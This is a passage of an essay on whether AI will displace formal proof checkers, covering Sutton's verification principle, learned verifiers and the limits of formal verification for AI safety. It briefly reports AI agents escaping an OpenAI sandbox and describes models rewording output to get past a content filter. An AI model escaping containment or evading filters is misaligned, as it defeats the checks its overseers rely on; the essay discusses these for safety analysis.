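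Checkers are also becoming practical for more tasks, because AI is reducing the work needed to write proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) illustrates how much work this used to take with seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, but he expects AI to change that. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues) describes work on automating such proofs.

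Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page paper on fluids. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. These figures exaggerate the saving because they compare hours of human labor with elapsed time on a large computer system, but the saving is still enormous.

Better generators make checkers useful in more places, provided someone can write the specification. Learned verifiers will probably take over much of the checking where nobody can write one. This would not displace any sound checkers, because the only alternatives there are human judgment and incomplete tests.

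### Sutton's verification principle

Long before writing *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that a successful AI must be able to determine for itself whether it is working correctly. His "verification principle" is that a system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and fix its mistakes, and it can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand, a limit Sutton sums up in the slogan "Never program anything bigger than your head".

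He begins with chess, where many early programs contained advice about which kinds of moves to make in which positions. As programmers added more advice, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and the programs became unreliable. Deep Blue instead searched through the consequences of each move to check whether it led to a good position.

Deep Blue verified only its choice of moves. It scored positions with a human-tuned formula that it couldn't assess. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did better because it assessed and improved its own scoring.

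In both programs, the effects of each move were certain, but Sutton points out that few everyday actions are so predictable. Someone who takes a bagel to Leslie's office can't be sure that Leslie will be there. Most AI systems of the time relied on people to enter the outcome of every action correctly by hand. Large databases of facts, such as CYC, had the same weakness. A database might contain the statement "Birds have wings", but the system had no way to check whether it was true.

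In a note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) explains why verification is hard. A system can store "there is a book on the table" in a few words, but verifying it involves the sights and sensations of picking up the book. A robot may also have a procedure for getting to the lunchroom but no test of whether it has arrived. If it identifies something as a doorway and then can't get through, it won't learn from the failure unless a person intervenes. Sutton proposes attaching a test to the knowledge. A robot that can try to sit on things and measure whether it succeeded can improve its own ability to recognize a chair.

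A proof kernel seems to meet this demand when the system is verifying proofs, but it may not when the system is verifying something else. An agent can run Lean whenever it needs to, learn from the errors, and make thousands of attempts without a person's help. The kernel is an outside program, but Sutton objects to dependence on people, not on tools. He accepts Deep Blue's search as verification even though programmers supplied the rules of chess.

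A kernel helps much less with definitions. If Lean's zeta function were defined wrongly, an agent could prove many theorems about the wrong function, and it would be in a similar position to CYC with its birds. Agents can do some testing themselves. DeepMind's agent had to prove that each translated definition of a number sequence produced the first few listed terms. But those terms came from a catalog that people maintain, so the test still relied on human knowledge.

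Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 speech, where he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Ordinary generative AI produces variations but doesn't evaluate them, so it may come up with a valuable new idea and then lose it. The evaluation can come from a person, a checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs successfully. Sutton counts AlphaProof and Claude Code among systems capable of true discovery. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes other agents that test and revise their code before returning it, so his criticism applies to a model that answers once and not to agents like these.

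Sutton still holds that an agent must be able to tell for itself that it is doing well, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He also expects future textbooks to recommend building in "some good domain knowledge", as long as the agent can go on developing its own.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed call training on synthetic data a mistake. Javed objects that people still have to decide which data is good, and Sutton objects that a simulated world never matches the real one. Neither objection applies strongly to AlphaProof's training, because Lean checked whether each proof was valid, and a theorem about whole numbers doesn't have to match a physical world. Both objections are much stronger for a robot, whose designers have no equivalent of Lean to check whether a simulated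 floor is slippery enough.

### What AI could take over

"AI will displace checkers" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would support each.

| What AI takes over | Evidence that would show it | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the checker | People rely on an AI-written checker whose soundness proof other checkers accept | Has happened, with con-leche |
| Choosing the specification | People rely on formal statements that nobody has read, and later audits find few errors | Some unread definitions are in use, without such audits |
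| Guiding the search | A search with learned judgments solves more problems for the same computation | Has happened, as in AlphaZero |
| Giving the final verdict | People stop running a sound checker that is available, and errors stay rare even when generators train against the learned verifier | Has not happened in the cases covered here |

An AI-written checker still applies fixed rules, and a bad learned guide can waste time but can't get a wrong answer accepted. Both developments therefore fit the view that checkers are like the rules of a game. Only a learned verifier that gives the final verdict would show that checkers were a temporary stage.

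"Choosing the specification" covers two jobs. One is translating a question someone has already asked into a formal statement. The AI's translation can be right or wrong, and the AI may become more reliable than people at this job. Aleph found 28 faulty statements in PutnamBench that human reviewers had missed. Researchers could test this ability directly by planting errors in correct formal statements and comparing how many the AI and human experts find.

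The other job is deciding what to ask for. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) suggests that people may be unable to hand this job to AI systems, because those systems aren't human and knowing what a person wants "may be inseparable from being one". This may be too pessimistic. An architect can design a suitable house without sharing the client's wishes, by asking questions and showing drafts, but the client still decides whether the house is what they wanted.

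Learned verifiers already make the final judgment in some training. For example, no person labeled the proofs in the last two rounds for DeepSeekMath-V2. For important results, however, people have run more checkers, including five on the Riemann proof after its release. *Asking the Right Question* predicts that formal checking will become more important as AI-generated arguments exceed what experts can review.

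Measuring a learned verifier's accuracy precisely enough to trust it in place of a formal checker would take a huge number of reliably labeled proofs. Formal checkers are the easiest source of those labels, so the best evidence for replacing them would probably have to come from proofs they had labeled.

### From checked proofs to AI safety

The lasting role of checkers suggests an argument about AI safety. If mathematicians still don't rely on learning alone to decide whether a proof is correct, perhaps developers shouldn't rely on it for safety either, and some properties must be designed and checked instead of learned. The argument can apply only to properties that someone can state formally. Here are some examples, along with what a proof of each would leave out:

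| Property | Formal statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A program stays within its memory | Every address it uses is in the permitted range | Whether its results are correct |
| An agent can't alter the payroll | No sequence of its requests changes the payroll table | Whether it can read or leak salaries |
| An automated contract limits losses | After any sequence of transactions, the amount owed is below a fixed sum | Whether the terms are fair |
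| An assistant is harmless | None that people agree on | |

For properties like the first three, testing is not enough. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain this by comparing the logical form of two claims:

- A statement is provable if *there is* a text that is a valid proof of it.
- A program is safe if, *for every* input and every number of steps, running it causes no violation.

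The claim that a program is unsafe is what logicians call Σ1 ("sigma one"), and a single example, such as a working exploit, proves it. The claim that a program is safe is Π1 ("pi one"), and successful tests prove it only if they cover every case. An attacker therefore has the easier task.

A better generator of tests doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a tester tries a limited number of inputs on each program and reports "no violation found" if they all pass. Kang and Kim prove that, under mild assumptions, infinitely many unsafe programs will get this report, however well the tester chooses its inputs. If only finitely many did, someone could list them and correct their reports. The corrected tester would then sort every program into safe or unsafe, which Turing's theorem on the halting problem rules out.

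Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far too many to check.

The important contrast is between tests and proofs, because safety can be proved, as other mathematical claims can. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a claim about every case, and a finite proof settled it. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program can still be proved safe. The proof usually relies on an invariant, like the one for the loop that adds odd numbers.

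Engineers can redesign a program to make its safety easier to prove, which gives them an advantage over mathematicians, who can't change a conjecture just because it is hard to prove. Kang and Kim recommend building systems with a proof in mind from the start, and proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees have a similar aim.

A proof of safety still depends on four things:

1. The checker must be sound. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness faults that OpenAI had reported.
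2. The underlying theory must be consistent. If a program were unsafe, some finite run would show it, and the theory could prove that this run causes a violation. A theory that also proved the program safe would contradict itself.
3. The definitions must express what people mean by safety.
4. The mathematical model must match the deployed system.

The last condition has no counterpart in pure mathematics, where there is no deployed system. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a sandbox at OpenAI through a component that could do more than the tests had assumed, and a proof based on the same assumption would not have stopped them.

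The bigger obstacle for a property like harmlessness is defining it. An explanation of how locks fail can be harmful or harmless, depending on who reads it and why. Belle and Marcus concede that formal methods, which they favor, may miss harms that nobody can quantify. A developer could use a formal rule instead, such as one that bans every phrase on a fixed list from the output. A filter could enforce the rule and a proof could confirm that the filter works, but a model could express the same content in other words. Training a model to get past the filter would encourage this rewording.

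One reply is to certify narrower properties. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* accepts that specifications contain mistakes and that nobody can verify everything, but argues that verifying the key parts of a system still lowers error rates dramatically. Limits on access are good candidates because they don't depend on what the model is trying to do. If no request from an agent can change the payroll table, that guarantee holds whether the agent is careless, confused or hostile. Cook suggests similar uses, such as proving that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under stated assumptions. The benefit of limiting access depends on how much of the possible harm requires that access, since an agent can give an employee bad medical advice without using the payroll table.

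A narrow guarantee also requires a finished proof. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* says proof checking is attractive for AI safety because a check can run on a laptop and catch mistakes without a person having to audit every output. But it also describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean reported only a few errors in his proof. A few errors in a proof can take far more work to fix than a few errors in an ordinary program, because a programmer can often change what the program is meant to do, but someone proving a theorem can't change the theorem. A safety proof with one gap may be nearly finished or impossible to finish, and it guarantees nothing until someone closes the gap.

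The argument from checkers to safety also confuses how a system was made with how people know that it works. AI agents wrote SAT solvers that nobody has read, and users can trust their answers because a checker confirms the certificates. An AI system could likewise write a safety-critical component, or the component could even be a trained network, if it came with a proof of the right property. The argument therefore supports checking but not a ban on learning, and it covers only properties that someone has specified. For harmlessness, developers still have to rely on training, monitoring and tests, and an attacker needs only one input that those tests missed.
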